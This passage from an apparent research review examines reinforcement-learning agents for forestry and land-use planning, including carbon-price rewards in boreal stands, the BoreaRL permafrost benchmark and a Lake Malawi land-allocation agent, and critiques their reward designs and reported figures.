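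Assmuth solved these models with conventional optimisation. *Assessing economic benefits and costs of carbon sinks in boreal rotation forestry* (Parkatti, Suominen and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning for even-aged Scots pine, counting carbon in trees, soil and wood products. The agent chose the rotation length and the timing and intensity of thinning. As the carbon price rose, thinning mattered less, and at a high enough price the agent stopped thinning and harvested only by clear-cut. Further increases postponed the clear-cut again.

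At 1 percent interest, raising the carbon price from zero to 100 euros increased discounted carbon uptake by 83 percent and the long-run carbon stock by 122 percent. The extra uptake was worth 1.9 to 3.7 times the cost of changing management, depending on the carbon price and the interest rate. This ratio is calculated with the same carbon price as the reward, so it is only as reliable as that price.

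Whether a carbon price favors clear-cuts or continuous cover can depend on which carbon pools the reward includes. Assmuth's detailed spruce model leaves out soil carbon, and at 2 percent interest, a carbon price of 30 euros moves the best policy from clear-cuts to continuous cover. Parkatti and others added soil carbon to that model in 2023. Gnista reports that, at 3 percent interest, continuous cover was then best up to 20 euros, but a price of 40 euros moved the best policy to clear-cuts with a long rotation.

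A carbon price does not always lengthen rotations. Gong and Susaeta (2025) point to earlier work in which it can shorten them when interest rates are low or wood products release their carbon slowly. Assmuth's analysis gives the extreme case, with no interest and products that never release their carbon. Felling then loses no stored carbon and clears the ground for faster growth.

The problem can also have more than one local optimum. Korhonen and Tahvonen (2023), in *Complexities in the simple optimization of wood production and carbon sinks*, show that a stand whose volume rises and later falls can have two, one with a finite rotation and one in which the owner never fells. A learning agent may settle on the worse one. For example, small changes to a policy that clear-cuts at 100 years may all lower its reward, even if never felling would be better.

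### Carbon, timber and water in a Korean forest

*Timber Harvest Planning Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the idea to a public forest, the 8,606-hectare Bongpyeong management zone in South Korea. It uses Q-learning to plan harvests in 353 forest units over 60 years, divided into six periods. The reward combines timber, carbon storage and water recharge, all converted into Korean won, with weights that vary by scenario.

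The carbon-priority scenario had the highest economic value, rising from about 576 billion won in the first period to 776 billion over the six periods. According to the study, it also provided a steady timber supply and a better balance of age classes.

This is weaker evidence for a carbon reward than it seems. The carbon value is the amount stored in living trees, excluding soil, deadwood and wood products, multiplied by a price of 28,879 won (roughly 20 euros) a tonne. This rewards stock, and if each period's total includes the whole stock, it counts the same tonne up to six times. A plan that keeps more trees will then score well because of how the reward is defined.

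The water value depends on soil depth and the volume of large pores in the soil. Unless felling changes the estimate of pore volume, every harvest plan gets the same water value, and the agent cannot learn to protect water. More of the protection comes from limits set before training, which bar the agent from cutting in wildlife protection areas, within 30 metres of water or on slopes steeper than 40 degrees.

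The better age balance could even harm wildlife. More than half of the zone holds trees over 60 years old, so balancing the ages would mean fewer old stands, which are where large dead trees build up.

### Deadwood

Gnista measured how a reward that includes only timber and carbon affects deadwood. Finnish forests have too little deadwood, which is one of the main causes of species loss there. Ecologists have proposed 20 cubic metres per hectare as a critical level for rare species. The spruce model counts every tree at least 10 centimetres thick that dies before harvest as deadwood until 5 percent of its mass is left. By the model's decay equation, a trunk 30 centimetres thick counts for about 67 years.

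In separate runs, Gnista removed the carbon price and paid for deadwood directly. The table gives the long-run average under each reward. Timber value is the discounted value of timber production starting from bare land.

| Price in the reward | Deadwood at 1% interest (m³ per hectare) | Timber value lost at 1% interest | Deadwood at 3% interest (m³ per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | – | 7.5 |
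| Carbon, €40 per tonne of CO₂ | 23.1 | 10% | 21.8 |
| Carbon, €100 | 37.6 | 43% | 64.1 |
| Carbon, €140 | 85.8 | 71% | 136.1 (no harvest) |
| Deadwood, €200 per m³ | 16.3 | 1% | 8.5 |
| Deadwood, €300 | 31.2 | 7% | 9.2 |
| Deadwood, €400 | 42.2 | 18% | 138.0 |

A carbon price of 40 euros was enough to raise deadwood above the 20-cubic-metre level at both interest rates, although the reward gave no credit for habitat. The agent kept more trees standing and let them grow larger, so more of them died of natural causes before harvest. The dead trees were also bigger. At 1 percent interest, the share of deadwood from trunks over 40 centimetres thick rose from zero at a carbon price of 40 euros to 46 percent at 200 euros.

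Carbon pricing is an expensive way to produce deadwood if that is the main aim. At 1 percent interest, a deadwood price of 400 euros produced 42 cubic metres of deadwood for an 18 percent loss of timber value, whereas a carbon price of 100 euros produced 38 cubic metres for a 43 percent loss. The carbon price also led to more carbon storage, so the comparison is fair only if the owner does not value carbon.

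At 3 percent interest, paying directly for deadwood worked badly. Raising the price from zero to 380 euros increased the long-run amount of deadwood only from 7.5 to 10 cubic metres. Between 390 and 391 euros, the best policy switched from harvesting every 30 years to producing deadwood with almost no harvesting.

Discounting explains much of this. The reward counted discounted deadwood, which rose by about two thirds at a price of 380 euros. The agent produced the extra deadwood early, when it added most to the reward, and later let the amount fall back almost to its old level. Species that live in dead trees need a continuous supply, so a reward for the right outcome can still miss the goal if it measures that outcome in the wrong way.

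Carbon and deadwood rise together when the starting point is ordinary timber management, but the policy with the most carbon may not have the most deadwood. In the Gnista thesis, at 1 percent interest and a carbon price of 200 euros, the agent clear-cuts every 280 years. The long-run carbon stock is 423 tonnes per hectare, compared with 377 in a stand that nobody harvests, but the managed stand has less deadwood, at 115 cubic metres instead of 136. These figures are an exception to the thesis's conclusion that managing for more carbon or more deadwood inevitably increases the other.

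Pine may show a similar effect. Gnista cites an earlier Finnish study in which pine stands built up more than 20 cubic metres of deadwood if their owners skipped thinning and clear-cut at the recommended size. The pine agent trained by Parkatti and colleagues also stopped thinning when the carbon price was high.

### Trees with no market value

Gnista's stand contains only spruce, so it cannot show effects on tree diversity. Assmuth studied a planted spruce stand into which birch and other broadleaved trees, such as aspen and maple, had seeded naturally. The broadleaves other than birch had no market value. Assmuth used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters its best candidates, to decide when to harvest, and a conventional solver to decide which trees to cut.

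With no carbon price, the best plan was to fell the unsaleable broadleaves at every harvest and leave them on the ground, because they competed with trees that would sell. At 25 euros a tonne, it was best to leave a few standing. At 50 euros, they made up as much volume as the birch, and they grew larger before felling, which added to the deadwood. With interest at 3 percent, continuous cover was best at every carbon price tested, from zero to 50 euros.

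Carbon has the same price in an aspen as in a spruce, so an unsaleable tree that had only competed with the others now earned money by storing carbon. Birch gained less because it tolerates shade poorly. At high carbon prices, the stand became so dense that the best plan was to fell birch at a much smaller size than spruce.

The reward in this model partly accounted for deadwood, since it included the carbon in dead trunks until they decayed but left out their value as habitat. It also treated the carbon in harvested timber as released at once and ignored soil carbon, and both choices affect how attractive it is to leave trees standing. Assmuth's growth model is also of the size-class type that Tahvonen and colleagues later found to distort harvest timing.

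### Where the benefit should carry over

These results show that a carbon reward does not always harm what it leaves out. They come from spruce-dominated boreal stands where the alternative was management for timber. Gnista found more deadwood at every carbon price tested, from 20 to 200 euros, but the largest increases came with little or no harvesting. At 3 percent interest, even the 40-euro price cut the discounted timber value by 60 percent, so an owner without carbon income would have little reason to follow the policy.

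The harvest options in a model matter as much as the carbon price. In both models, dead trees stay in the forest. If the owner could sell them as fuel, or had to clear them after an insect outbreak, a denser stand might not leave more deadwood. Gnista's model also leaves out storms and insect outbreaks, which could suddenly add deadwood and release carbon.

In both models, the owner must replant spruce after every clear-cut, so the main way to gain carbon is to keep the existing trees longer. If the owner could replace them with a faster-growing plantation, the same carbon price might favour felling the old stand, and the deadwood and unsaleable broadleaves would lose the protection that delayed felling gave them.

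## The BoreaRL benchmark: its rewards and what the agents learned

In the Finnish spruce models, a carbon price left more deadwood in the forest even though the reward didn't include deadwood. BoreaRL makes it possible to check whether rewarding carbon also affects permafrost. It gives each year of management two scores, one for carbon and one for the heat that flows into and out of the permafrost. A *preference weight* between 0 and 1 sets how much the carbon score counts. At a weight of 1, the agent is rewarded only for carbon, but the benchmark still records the permafrost score.

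Dsouza and colleagues presented BoreaRL at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference. Researchers have often tested agents with several objectives on games. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), which introduces another benchmark for such agents, cites Deep Sea Treasure and Fruit Tree Navigation as examples and notes that custom scenarios or objectives are hard to build in them. BoreaRL uses the same programming interface as the standard collection of these games, so researchers can run existing algorithms on it with little change.

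### The task

An episode lasts 50 years. Each year the agent picks one of the 25 combinations of density change and target conifer share, and the simulator runs for a year. Thinning cannot take a stand below 150 stems per hectare, and planting cannot take it above 2,000.

Thinning removes trees more than 100 years old first, and the agent receives a penalty if it thins when there are none. A seedling planted in the first year is only about 50 years old when the episode ends, so the agent can never thin its own trees without the penalty. Once the original old trees are gone, an agent that has planted too densely has to wait for trees to die naturally, at 2 to 3 percent a year.

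BoreaRL has two training modes. In *site-specific* mode, the site and its weather are fixed and the temperature has no random variation. Dsouza and colleagues trained five agents this way, each with a different random seed for the site. In *generalist* mode, every episode has a new site and new weather, so the agent has to find a policy that works across all of them. The researchers trained one generalist agent for each method and averaged its results over 100 test episodes.

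The agent observes 43 numbers in site-specific mode and 105 in generalist mode, where the extra 62 describe the physical properties of the site. The shared 43 include the stand's density, species and ages, recent fires and insect outbreaks, and seven figures on recent carbon flows, which show whether carbon is rising. They do not include soil temperature, snow depth or last year's heat flow into the permafrost, so the agent has to infer conditions underground.

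### The carbon reward

The yearly carbon reward is

r_c = clip( clip(ΔC / 2, −1, 1) − p_biomass − p_soil − p_density − p_action, −1, 1 )

ΔC is the year's change in carbon stored in trees, soil and wood products, measured in kilograms per square metre. The clip function replaces any value outside the range −1 to 1 with the nearer limit. With no penalties, a gain of 0.3 kilograms per square metre gives a reward of 0.15.

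The general formula also includes bonuses for the total carbon stock and for carbon in wood products, but the detailed version multiplies both by zero. The agent therefore earns its reward from yearly change, and discounting biases it towards early gains.

The four penalties are meant to keep the forest realistic:

| Penalty | When it applies | Size | Carbon gain that would offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
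| Biomass cap | Living trees hold more than 15 kg per m² | 0.033 a year for each kg above the cap | 0.067 kg |
| Soil cap | Soil holds more than 20 kg per m² | 0.025 a year for each kg above the cap | 0.05 kg |
| Density | The stand has 2,000 stems per hectare or more | 1 | 2 kg |
| Ineffective action | Thinning with no old trees, or planting at maximum density | 0.5 for thinning, 1 for planting | 1 kg or 2 kg |

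Storing carbon above the caps eventually lowers the agent's total reward, because the penalty recurs every year while the reward for gaining carbon comes only once. A kilogram above the biomass cap adds 0.5 to the reward when the trees take it up and subtracts 0.033 in every later year, so after 15 years the agent has lost more than it gained. For carbon above the soil cap, this takes 20 years.

The soil cap could even reward carbon loss, the opposite of what the designers want. Suppose a site starts with 24 kilograms of soil carbon per square metre. The 4 kilograms above the cap would incur a penalty of 0.1 a year, or 5 points over the episode without discounting. Losing those 4 kilograms early would subtract only 2 points in total. An agent maximizing only the carbon reward would therefore do better there to let some of the soil carbon escape.

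The clip also limits the penalty for a bad year. A loss of 5 kilograms in one year lowers the reward by no more than a loss of 2, although the agent can later earn the full reward as the forest regains all 5. The agent can hardly exploit this because it can remove at most 100 stems per hectare in a year, but a severe fire could cause such a loss.

### Cheap thinning of old trees

Thinning reduces the reward only slightly because the simulator counts most of the carbon in thinned trees as stored in wood products. At a stored share of 75 percent, the middle of the simulator's usual range, removing 1 kilogram of carbon from the stand lowers the carbon account by only 0.25 kilograms and the reward by 0.125. Dsouza and colleagues also give a stored share of 95 percent, which would shrink the loss of reward to 0.025.

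Because no decay rate is given for the products, that small charge appears to be final. In the Finnish example, the owner paid for about 70 percent of the felled carbon.

The reward especially favors thinning in a stand above the biomass cap. Removing each excess kilogram lowers the reward by 0.125 once but avoids a penalty of 0.033 a year, so the agent recovers the loss in about four years. Thinning without old trees brings a penalty, so the agent loses the least reward by removing the oldest ones. The reward has no term for the wildlife that depends on these trees or on the deadwood they would have become.

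### The thaw reward

The other yearly reward measures heat at the boundary between the deep soil and the permafrost:

r_t = clip( (F_cool − 2.5 · F_warm) / 40, −1, 1 )

F_cool and F_warm are the year's total cooling and warming heat flows, in megajoules per square metre. Dsouza and colleagues multiply F_warm by 2.5 as a precaution, because thawed permafrost often cannot be restored.

If cooling is 10 and warming is 8, the thaw score is (10 − 20) / 40 = −0.25, even though the permafrost lost more heat than it gained that year. With cooling of 10, the score is positive only if warming stays below 4. A negative thaw score therefore means that heat flowed down at some point in the year, but not necessarily that the ground became warmer overall.

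The reward would also tend to give colder permafrost a worse thaw score, even though it is further from melting. Heat flows faster towards colder ground, so a site whose permafrost the simulator fixes at −5 °C would tend to score worse than an otherwise identical site at −1 °C.

The units of the heat totals are also unclear. Dsouza and colleagues use megajoules in one passage and degree-days, a measure of temperature over time, in others. They divide by 40 in both cases, so it is hard to know how much heat a given score represents.

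They also compared three versions of the thaw formula. With equal weights on cooling and warming, an agent accepted a warming flow of about 5 megajoules. Using the ratio of the two reduced this to about 2, and the precautionary factor of 2.5 reduced it to about 0.1. This suggests that the precautionary factor changes what agents do, but they do not specify the learning method, the preference weight or the sites for this comparison. The 0.1 figure also cannot hold for every agent, because one of the generalist agents below has a thaw score that is possible only with at least 0.48 megajoules of warming a year.

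### What a preference weight means

BoreaRL combines the two rewards by *scalarisation*, which turns several rewards into one number. If w is the carbon weight, the combined reward is

r = w · r_c + (1 − w) · r_t

In the examples above, carbon scored 0.15 and thaw scored −0.25, so the sum is 0.15w − 0.25(1 − w) = 0.4w − 0.25, which is positive only if w is above 0.625. If the alternative scored zero on both, an agent considering only that year would choose the warming, carbon-gaining option only if w were above 0.625.

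At a weight of 0.5, gaining 1 kilogram of carbon per square metre is worth the same as avoiding 8 megajoules of warming. This exchange rate follows from the factor of 2.5 and the divisors of 2 and 40, which put the carbon and permafrost rewards on a similar numerical scale for training. It is not an estimate of which outcome matters more for the climate. Someone who thought the two goals equally important but wanted a different exchange rate would need a different weight.

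Neither reward includes the extra sunlight that a darker forest absorbs, except where the resulting heat reaches the permafrost. Dsouza and colleagues also list timber income and biodiversity as objectives to add.

### The learning methods

Each generalist agent is *preference-conditioned*, meaning that a single neural network receives the preference weight along with its observations and is trained on many different weights. A manager could then change priorities by changing the weight, without training a new agent. This works only if the network learns to respond to the weight, and some of the BoreaRL agents did not.

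*Expected Utility Policy Gradient* (EUPG) adjusts the policy to make actions more likely when they lead to a high total reward. The network's input also includes the carbon and thaw rewards collected so far. Dsouza and colleagues used a fixed-weight version, which keeps one weight throughout training, and a variable-weight version, which draws a new weight for each episode.

*PPO Gated* uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The network has separate outputs for planting and for the other actions, and a filter blocks invalid choices, such as planting at maximum density or thinning when there are no old trees.

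*Curriculum PPO* adds a site selector. Before an episode, the selector gives the site a score between 0 and 1, and the agent trains there only if the score is above a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.5. It falls by 0.1 percent, which lets in more sites, if the agent does better on accepted sites than on skipped ones, and rises by 0.1 percent if the agent does worse.

The two PPO methods use the same network size, learning rate and discount factor, so the selector is the main known difference between them. Variable-weight EUPG uses a larger network, a higher learning rate and no discounting. Its results may reflect those settings as much as the algorithm.

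### The scores

The table gives average totals over 50-year test episodes for some of the weights tested. The last column combines the two scores using that row's weight.

| Method | Carbon weight | Carbon score | Thaw score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum PPO | 0 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Curriculum PPO | 0.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| Curriculum PPO | 1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| PPO Gated | 0 | 8.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
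| PPO Gated | 0.6 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| PPO Gated | 1 | 7.1 | −1.5 | 7.1 |
| Variable-weight EUPG | 0 | −0.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Variable-weight EUPG | 0.44 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Variable-weight EUPG | 0.89 | −1.8 | 1.0 | −1.5 |

The combined score, averaged over all the weights reported for each method, is 8.5 for Curriculum PPO, 4.7 for PPO Gated and 1.7 for variable-weight EUPG. The sets of weights differ slightly between methods, but not by enough to explain these gaps.

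Dsouza and colleagues estimate the best possible total at about 50 for each objective. Reaching that total for carbon would require a gain of 100 kilograms per square metre, but the caps allow only 35 in trees and soil before penalties begin. Curriculum PPO's carbon score of 10 corresponds to a gain of about 20 kilograms over 50 years if penalties were negligible, already more than half of what the caps allow. For an agent that rarely stores carbon in products, the highest realistic score is therefore much closer to 10 than to 50.

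The thaw scores are also easier to interpret as yearly figures. PPO Gated's −1.5 averages −0.03 a year, which means that 2.5 times the warming exceeded the cooling by about 1.2 megajoules. This could happen with 10 megajoules of cooling and 4.5 of warming, in which case the permafrost would still have lost heat overall.

Agents trained with fixed weights chose different forests depending on those weights. With all the weight on carbon, they raised the density to 1,280 stems per hectare, while those with all the weight on thaw kept it at 1,000 to 1,020. The carbon-only agents hardly changed the share of conifers. Agents with mixed weights had the most conifers, and only those trained on thaw alone moved towards mainly broadleaved stands. The paper's general statement that carbon-focused policies favour dense conifer stands fits the carbon-only agents less well than it fits PPO Gated, which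 usually ended with 75 to 95 percent conifers in tests.

Dsouza and colleagues also tried four fixed rules: leave the density unchanged, plant 100 stems a year with half of them conifers, aim for 1,000 stems per hectare, or convert the stand to conifers. They plot these rules against the learned policies, but their numerical breakdown of carbon and thaw covers only the learned policies. The most important comparison is with leaving the density unchanged, because if an unmanaged stand on the same sites had a thaw score of 7, the agent would have contributed very little to Curriculum PPO's 7.3.

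### Did the carbon-only weight harm permafrost?

With all the weight on carbon, PPO Gated scored 7.1 on carbon and −1.5 on thaw, while Curriculum PPO scored 10.0 and 7.3. Moving Curriculum PPO's weight from thaw to carbon raised its carbon score from 2.5 to 10.0 and lowered its thaw score by only 0.5. Taken at face value, these results show that an agent in BoreaRL can pursue carbon alone and leave its thaw score almost unchanged.

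The physics may explain this. Dsouza and colleagues list leaf area as helping both objectives, because more leaves take up more carbon and shade the ground. A higher share of conifers also gains carbon but warms the soil. The effect of a carbon reward on permafrost would then depend on how the agent gains carbon. Curriculum PPO settled on moderate densities and mixed species, whereas PPO Gated planted quickly and favoured conifers.

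PPO Gated's results at other weights make it seem less likely that the carbon reward caused its poor thaw scores. With no weight on carbon, it still scored −0.2 on thaw, only 1.3 points better than with all the weight on carbon. That setting also gave its highest carbon score, 8.8. Its best thaw score came at a carbon weight of 0.6, so a manager using this agent to protect permafrost would have got a better result with that weight than with no weight on carbon. This is a failure of training, because the network could represent a policy that scored 4.2 on thaw.

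One can test whether an agent follows its weight by increasing the carbon weight step by step and checking that carbon does not fall and thaw does not rise. Dsouza and colleagues report violations in 100 percent of steps for PPO Gated, 66.7 percent for variable-weight EUPG and 50 percent for Curriculum PPO. The figures for the two PPO methods can be reproduced from the average scores if a step counts as a violation when either objective moves the wrong way. Curriculum PPO's carbon score rose at all four steps, and its two violations are rises in thaw of 0.3 and 0.1, small enough to be partly chance.

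Even so, a preference-conditioned agent with its weight set to 1 may behave differently from an agent trained only on carbon, because its network also learned from episodes in which thaw counted. The fixed-weight agents would give a cleaner test of a carbon-only reward, but the numerical breakdown does not include their thaw scores.

### A site selector that never learned

Site selection is the larger difficulty in interpreting Curriculum PPO's scores. In the main text, Dsouza and colleagues describe a network that evaluates how much the agent could learn from an episode. They explain in the appendix that this network has random weights and is never trained, so its ranking of the sites stays fixed. The threshold can move up or down that ranking, but moving it does not correct the position of a misranked site.

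The sites it accepted were nevertheless mostly north of 60°N, with a potential warming flow of about 0.5 megajoules, while the rejected sites were south of 60°N, with about 8. A random network has no information about thaw, but it might produce this split by chance if its score happened to rise with latitude. A different random start could then favour the southern sites. Because Dsouza and colleagues trained only one generalist agent per method, their results cannot show how often a random selector would choose so well.

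*BOREA-RL*, the slides for the researchers' conference presentation, suggests that selection probably works by removing "trap" episodes, which are sites with highly variable results that would push the network in conflicting directions. This is plausible, but the slides give only final scores and site statistics as evidence, not measurements of the conflicting updates. Training PPO Gated only on northern sites would test the idea directly, as would repeating the training with ten different random selectors.

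Another possible explanation for the scores is that the selector also filtered Curriculum PPO's 100 test sites, which would have made the test easier. Dsouza and colleagues do not report whether it did. If cooling were the same, the difference of 7.5 megajoules between accepted and rejected sites would be worth 2.5 × 7.5 / 40 = 0.47 thaw points a year, or about 23 points over an episode. Curriculum PPO's advantage over PPO Gated at full carbon weight is 8.8 points, so even partial filtering could account for all of it.

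The spread of the scores makes this harder to settle. If PPO Gated's test had included equal numbers of sites at both extremes, the standard deviation of its thaw scores should have been roughly 12 points, but the reported standard deviations are only 1.5 to 2.5. Perhaps the potential warming figures do not hold once an agent manages the site, or the test sites were more alike than the training sites. Until someone checks, Curriculum PPO's high thaw score is weak evidence of good management.

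Choosing easy sites can still be sensible. Dsouza and colleagues conclude that some places are poor choices for planting whatever the manager does afterwards, and a planting programme could use a tool that identifies them. Such a tool would only inform where to plant, so it would not help the manager of an existing southern stand.

### Why the thaw reward looked hard to learn

Dsouza and colleagues' central finding is that the carbon objective is much easier to learn than the thaw objective. Agents rewarded only for carbon improved quickly, while thaw-only agents hardly improved in either mode. *BOREA-RL* attributes this to the steady, almost immediate feedback from growing trees. It argues that heat flow into deep soil responds slowly and unpredictably, and that the damage accumulates irreversibly.

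The thaw-only agents also failed to improve in site-specific mode, where the weather is fixed, so unpredictable weather cannot fully explain their failure. Irreversible damage cannot have contributed either, because the simulator's permafrost never warms. The factor of 2.5 is only a substitute for irreversibility.

Slow feedback is a more convincing explanation. A seedling takes years to grow a crown that can shade the ground, while planting may change the carbon balance sooner. The missing soil measurements could add to the problem, because without soil temperature an agent has difficulty telling whether a poor thaw score came from its own planting or from heat already stored in the ground.

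The agents may also have had little to learn. A learning curve can be flat because the agent fails to find a better policy or because no better policy exists. Dsouza and colleagues found that some sites allow much higher thaw scores than others, however they are managed. Curriculum PPO's average thaw scores stay between 7.3 and 8.1 at every weight, which is consistent with management having little effect on the score. PPO Gated's average scores vary from −1.5 to 4.2, which suggests that management does affect the score, provided that the test sites were the same at each weight.

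Researchers could distinguish between these explanations in site-specific mode, where the weather repeats exactly. They could use an ordinary search over sequences of actions to estimate the best thaw score available at each site. If that score were far above the agent's, the learning method would be at fault, but if the two were close, the thaw objective would only look hard because most of it was outside the agent's control.

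### Growing seasons and frozen ground

Dsouza and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between growing season length and the thaw reward. Season length also correlated with cooling by evaporation from leaves (0.82) and with the solar heat reaching the ground (−0.75). They conclude from this that suitable forest management can protect permafrost, because a longer season gives the trees more time to shade and cool the soil.

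The agent does not control the length of the season. Before the agent's first action, the simulator draws the start of growth from days 130 to 150 of the year and the start of autumn from days 260 to 280. The correlation shows that sites with better thaw scores also have more leaf cooling, but it cannot show how much of the difference in scores came from planting or thinning. *BOREA-RL* is more careful here and reports only that longer seasons correlate with better thaw outcomes.

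The finding also fits poorly with the pattern in the site selector. Dsouza and colleagues say latitude helps determine season length in the simulator. If seasons are shorter further north, as in reality, a benefit from long seasons should favour southern sites, but the sites with low warming potential were in the north. Both patterns could be true if other site properties matter more, but neither isolates the effect of management. Isolating it would require running different policies on the same sites with the same weather.

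### Figures that do not agree

Some of the published numbers conflict. Dsouza and colleagues give approximate scores in a table that explains each method's strategy, and average scores at each preference weight in a more detailed table.

| Method | Carbon and thaw in the table of strategies | Carbon range in the detailed table | Thaw range in the detailed table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum PPO | 8 and 6 | 2.5 to 10.0 | 7.3 to 8.1 |
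| PPO Gated | 9 and −5 | 7.1 to 8.8 | −1.5 to 4.2 |
| Variable-weight EUPG | 1 and 8 | −1.8 to 1.7 | −0.2 to 5.8 |

The thaw figures in the table of strategies all lie outside the ranges in the detailed table. The size of the differences between agents changes, and so does the ranking, with variable-weight EUPG protecting permafrost best in the table of strategies and Curriculum PPO in the detailed table. Dsouza and colleagues also describe EUPG's forests inconsistently. The table of strategies lists low density and broadleaved trees, but elsewhere they report steadily rising density and conifer shares of 35 to 65 percent.

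The *hypervolume* figures have a similar problem. Hypervolume is a common measure of how good a whole set of trade-offs is. For two objectives, it is the total area covered by rectangles drawn from each result to a reference point worse than all of them, counting overlaps once. The area is larger if the policies score high and offer good choices at several balances between the objectives.

With a reference point of −2 on both objectives, PPO Gated's results cover a total area of 65.2. Its result of 8.4 on carbon and 4.2 on thaw covers 10.4 × 6.2 = 64.5, its result of 8.8 and −0.2 adds 0.7, and the others lie inside the area already covered. The same calculation gives 119.8 for Curriculum PPO and 24.5 for variable-weight EUPG, but the published values are 84.3 and 14.2. Another reference point would change the areas, but any point worse than every result gives Curriculum PPO more than 110,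 so the published 84.3 cannot come from these average scores.

Curriculum PPO ranks first by both sets of hypervolumes. Because of the mismatch, though, a researcher with a new method should recalculate the hypervolumes for all the methods before comparing them.

### Released code and later use

Dsouza and colleagues have released the simulator, the training and evaluation scripts, the settings for both modes and the random seeds for their reported runs, so other researchers could check whether the test sites went through the selector and whether wood products decay in the code. As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or a study that trains agents on BoreaRL. A useful replication would use the same 100 unfiltered sites to compare the learned policies with the rule of leaving the density unchanged, and would report carbon and thaw separately.

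## Choosing land uses and restoration sites across a map

BoreaRL's agent manages one stand. Regional planners also have to decide where to act, for example which fields to return to forest or which degraded areas to restore first. They usually divide the map into square cells.

In one version of the problem, each cell holds several classes of land, and the agent converts one class into another. If s(i,k) is the share of cell i under class k, an action moves a share Δ from class a to class b:

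s(i,a) → s(i,a) − Δ and s(i,b) → s(i,b) + Δ

In another version, the agent selects whole cells to protect or restore. It usually scores each cell and takes those with the highest scores, because it cannot compare every possible selection. There are more than 10^240 ways to pick 100 cells out of 10,000.

The value of a cell also depends on the cells around it and on those already chosen. A small wood is more useful to wildlife if it is next to another wood. A second reserve with the same ten species as the first adds less than one with six species the first lacks. A reward that adds up a fixed value for each cell misses both effects.

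### Land use valued in dollars

*RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (Yao, 2026) trained an agent to change land use in a 25-kilometre square on the lake's western shore. Water covers 45 percent of the square, crops 25 percent, rangeland 20 percent and trees 0.3 percent. The square is divided into cells 500 metres across, and the agent works on patches of 10 by 10 cells. Each action converts up to a fifth of one cell, and an episode lasts up to 500 actions.

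The reward is based on *ecosystem service value* rather than carbon. This is a monetary estimate of the benefits land provides, such as food, clean water and flood control. Yao took the ratios between the values of different land classes from a global synthesis of more than 300 case studies, then scaled them to a local estimate of $554 per hectare per year for a wetland in southern Malawi.

| Land class | Dollars per hectare a year | Rescaled value | Can the agent change it? |
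|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland | 1,136 | 1.00 | No |
| Water | 554 | 0.49 | No |
| Crops, with a 1.35 multiplier | 332 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Built land | 295 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Trees | 238 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Rangeland | 184 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Bare ground | 0 | 0.00 | Yes |

The rescaled value is the dollar value divided by the wetland's dollar value. This cancels out the local estimate of 554, since doubling it would double every dollar value and leave the rescaled values unchanged. The agent's preferences therefore depend on the global ratios and one multiplier, which Yao applied to crops to represent regenerative farming, a set of methods meant to rebuild the soil. Without the multiplier, crops are worth 246 dollars, less than built land. With any multiplier above 1.2, crops rank first.

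The ecological part of the reward is based on a sum, over all cells, of each class's share times its rescaled value. At each step, the agent receives the change in that sum. Converting a fifth of a cell from rangeland to built land adds 0.2 × (0.26 − 0.16) = 0.02, however much built land there already is. Under this sum alone, the best patch is covered entirely by the most valuable class.

Yao trained one agent on this sum alone, apparently with the lower crop value. The agent expanded built land aggressively. The training had worked, because built land was the most valuable class the agent could create.

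### Adding location to the reward

In the main version, Yao added terms that depend on where each class lies:

V_spatial = C_trees + 4·C_crops + 2·C_built − 6·P_water + 5·B_trees

Each C is a logarithm that increases as a class forms larger, more solid blocks. P_water increases with the amount of crops and built land beside water, and B_trees increases with the amount of trees beside water. A separate rule prevents the agent from adding crops or built land in any cell next to water.

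These terms protect the shore, but they also favour crops elsewhere. On a patch with no water, a solid block of one class across all 100 cells gives a C of 5.9. Covering the patch with crops would score about 53, with 29 for the land itself and 24 for the block. Trees would score 27, with 21 for the land and 6 for the block. The logarithm discourages a single land use, because starting a second block adds more to the score than extending the first. A patch split evenly between blocks of crops and built land would score about 58.

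The agent with the spatial terms and the lower crop value made a mix of conversions and clustered new built land. The agent with the raised crop value mainly turned rangeland and bare ground into crops. Both agents added trees along the shore.

Raising the crop value by 35 percent changed the agent's main conversion, and Yao changed nothing else between those runs. The effect of removing the spatial terms is less certain, because the agent without them also had different training settings, which could account for some of its behaviour.

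Yao judged the "ecological realism" of the maps to be low without the spatial terms and high with them, but did not base this rating on measurements of species or water quality. Lake Malawi has more than 1,000 fish species found nowhere else, but neither the reward nor the results include any measure of fish. There is no penalty for fields more than one cell from the water, although their fertiliser could still wash into the lake.

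### A limit that could not work

To protect the water cycle, Yao also set a limit that would end an episode early if total *evapotranspiration*, the water that land and plants release into the air, fell too far. But the tolerance was 1.0, which allows a fall of 100 percent, so the limit never restrained the agent.

Halving the tolerance would not have restrained the agent. In Yao's data, evapotranspiration is highest from trees, at 934 kilograms of water per square metre a year, and lowest from bare ground, at 592. Even clearing a fully forested area to bare ground would therefore reduce it by only 37 percent. Converting rangeland to crops reduces it by about 9 percent on the converted land, so restraining this agent would require a tolerance of a few percent.

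### Why a simple search won

Yao compared the agent with a greedy search, which tries every permitted action at each step and takes the one with the largest immediate reward. On 24 test grids, the search raised the total value by an average of 12.95 and the agent by 8.50. Random actions lowered it by 4.82. The search beat the agent on every grid, but the grids are overlapping copies of at most eight patches, so they provide fewer than 24 independent tests.

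Most of the agent's shortfall came from the shoreline. The two methods gained almost the same value from the land classes themselves. After weighting, the crops and built land that the agent left beside water accounted for 2.1 points of the 4.45-point gap, and its missing shoreline trees accounted for another 1.0. Yao suggests that the agent could not locate the water, because its observations left out all the protected classes. Too little training and the large number of possible actions may also have contributed.

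The task also gives a learning agent little chance to show an advantage, because nothing grows or spreads between steps and a method that looks only one step ahead can work well. Such a method would work badly for thinning a stand, where the benefit may take decades to appear.

### Carbon against the amount of land changed

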